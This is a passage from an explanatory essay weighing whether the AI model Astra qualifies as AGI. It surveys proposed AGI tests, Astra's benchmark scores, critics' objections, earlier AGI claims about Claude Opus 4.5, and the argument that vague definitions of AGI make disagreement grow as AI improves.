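The proposed tests require very different abilities. To pass the Lovelace Test, an AI must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and the Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree by taking the same classes as people. Astra would need a capable robot body to pass the Coffee Test, so its mathematics scores aren't relevant there. The evidence for the Lovelace Test and Turing's game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly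 evaluated Astra on some of the other listed abilities.

Astra's available scores varied widely. It got 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, the test of using ordinary computer programs, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, it scored 57.2 percent with tools. Probably no single person could match that last score, though it would be a failing grade on many exams. None of these tests has a score at which its designers would say that AI has become general.

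ARC Prize comes closer to setting such a condition. It doesn't treat mastery of its puzzle games as proof of AGI, but it wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness. Astra scored only 62.7 percent with that harness, so by this requirement it was not yet AGI in September, despite its near-perfect score with the other harness. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

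Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the claims. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. This standard is strict, because Astra fails it if it can't do even one of those things. It resembles the search for failures in the second stage of Shane Legg's test. If Walsh is right and the task Astra can't do is cognitive, Astra isn't even minimal AGI. Gary Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, which at least give judges something to examine.

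Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But that reason counts equally against confidently saying that it isn't, since the question has no definite answer until someone settles what the term means.

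Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection, from independent researchers and benchmark creators who say Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimized prompts. The objection doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 results well, because the largest difference there came from how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep. It would matter more for a test where careful prompting supplied part of the answer.

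### Earlier claims, and a target that blurs up close

Others had made similar claims before, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Cotra disagreed, because the model still couldn't do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She didn't think a better harness would solve the problem. In her view, AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which made them unreliable on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at single tasks. She also said this wasn't the most interesting thing to argue about, and proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a clearer milestone.

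Running a business was still hard for AI in 2026. Huxiu describes an AI managing a small San Francisco shop that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI also automatically approved every request for staff leave. The missed rent and automatic approvals are better evidence than the loss of the poor judgment that Cotra had in mind, because many new shops with human managers also lose money.

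If Ball is right that Claude Opus 4.5 met the charter's definition, a rival built AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI's promise to stop competing should then have applied even earlier, provided that it considered Anthropic safety-conscious. OpenAI kept competing. It may have disagreed with Ball, as Cotra did, but the charter names no outside judge to settle the question.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has suggested that these disputes are growing as AI improves because a vague definition can seem clear until AI comes close to meeting it. For example, if three people define AGI differently and AI meets their definitions in 2024, 2028 and 2036, they would disagree between 2024 and 2036 about whether AGI has arrived.

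| AI meets the definition in | Seen from 2000 | Seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24 years away | 2 years ago |
| 2028 | 28 years away | 2 years away |
| 2036 | 36 years away | 10 years away |

In 2000 all three could say that AGI was a few decades away, and the 12-year gap between their definitions would hardly matter compared with their uncertainty about the technology. They can't agree in 2026 on whether AGI has arrived, although the gap hasn't grown.

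Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the arguments over Astra, reasoning that AGI hasn't arrived because its arrival would have ended the dispute. That would work for an event as unmistakable as the first atomic explosion. But AGI has several definitions, so people will keep arguing until AI meets the strictest one that anyone takes seriously. In the example, Huxiu's rule would date AGI to 2036 at the earliest, 12 years after AI met the first definition.
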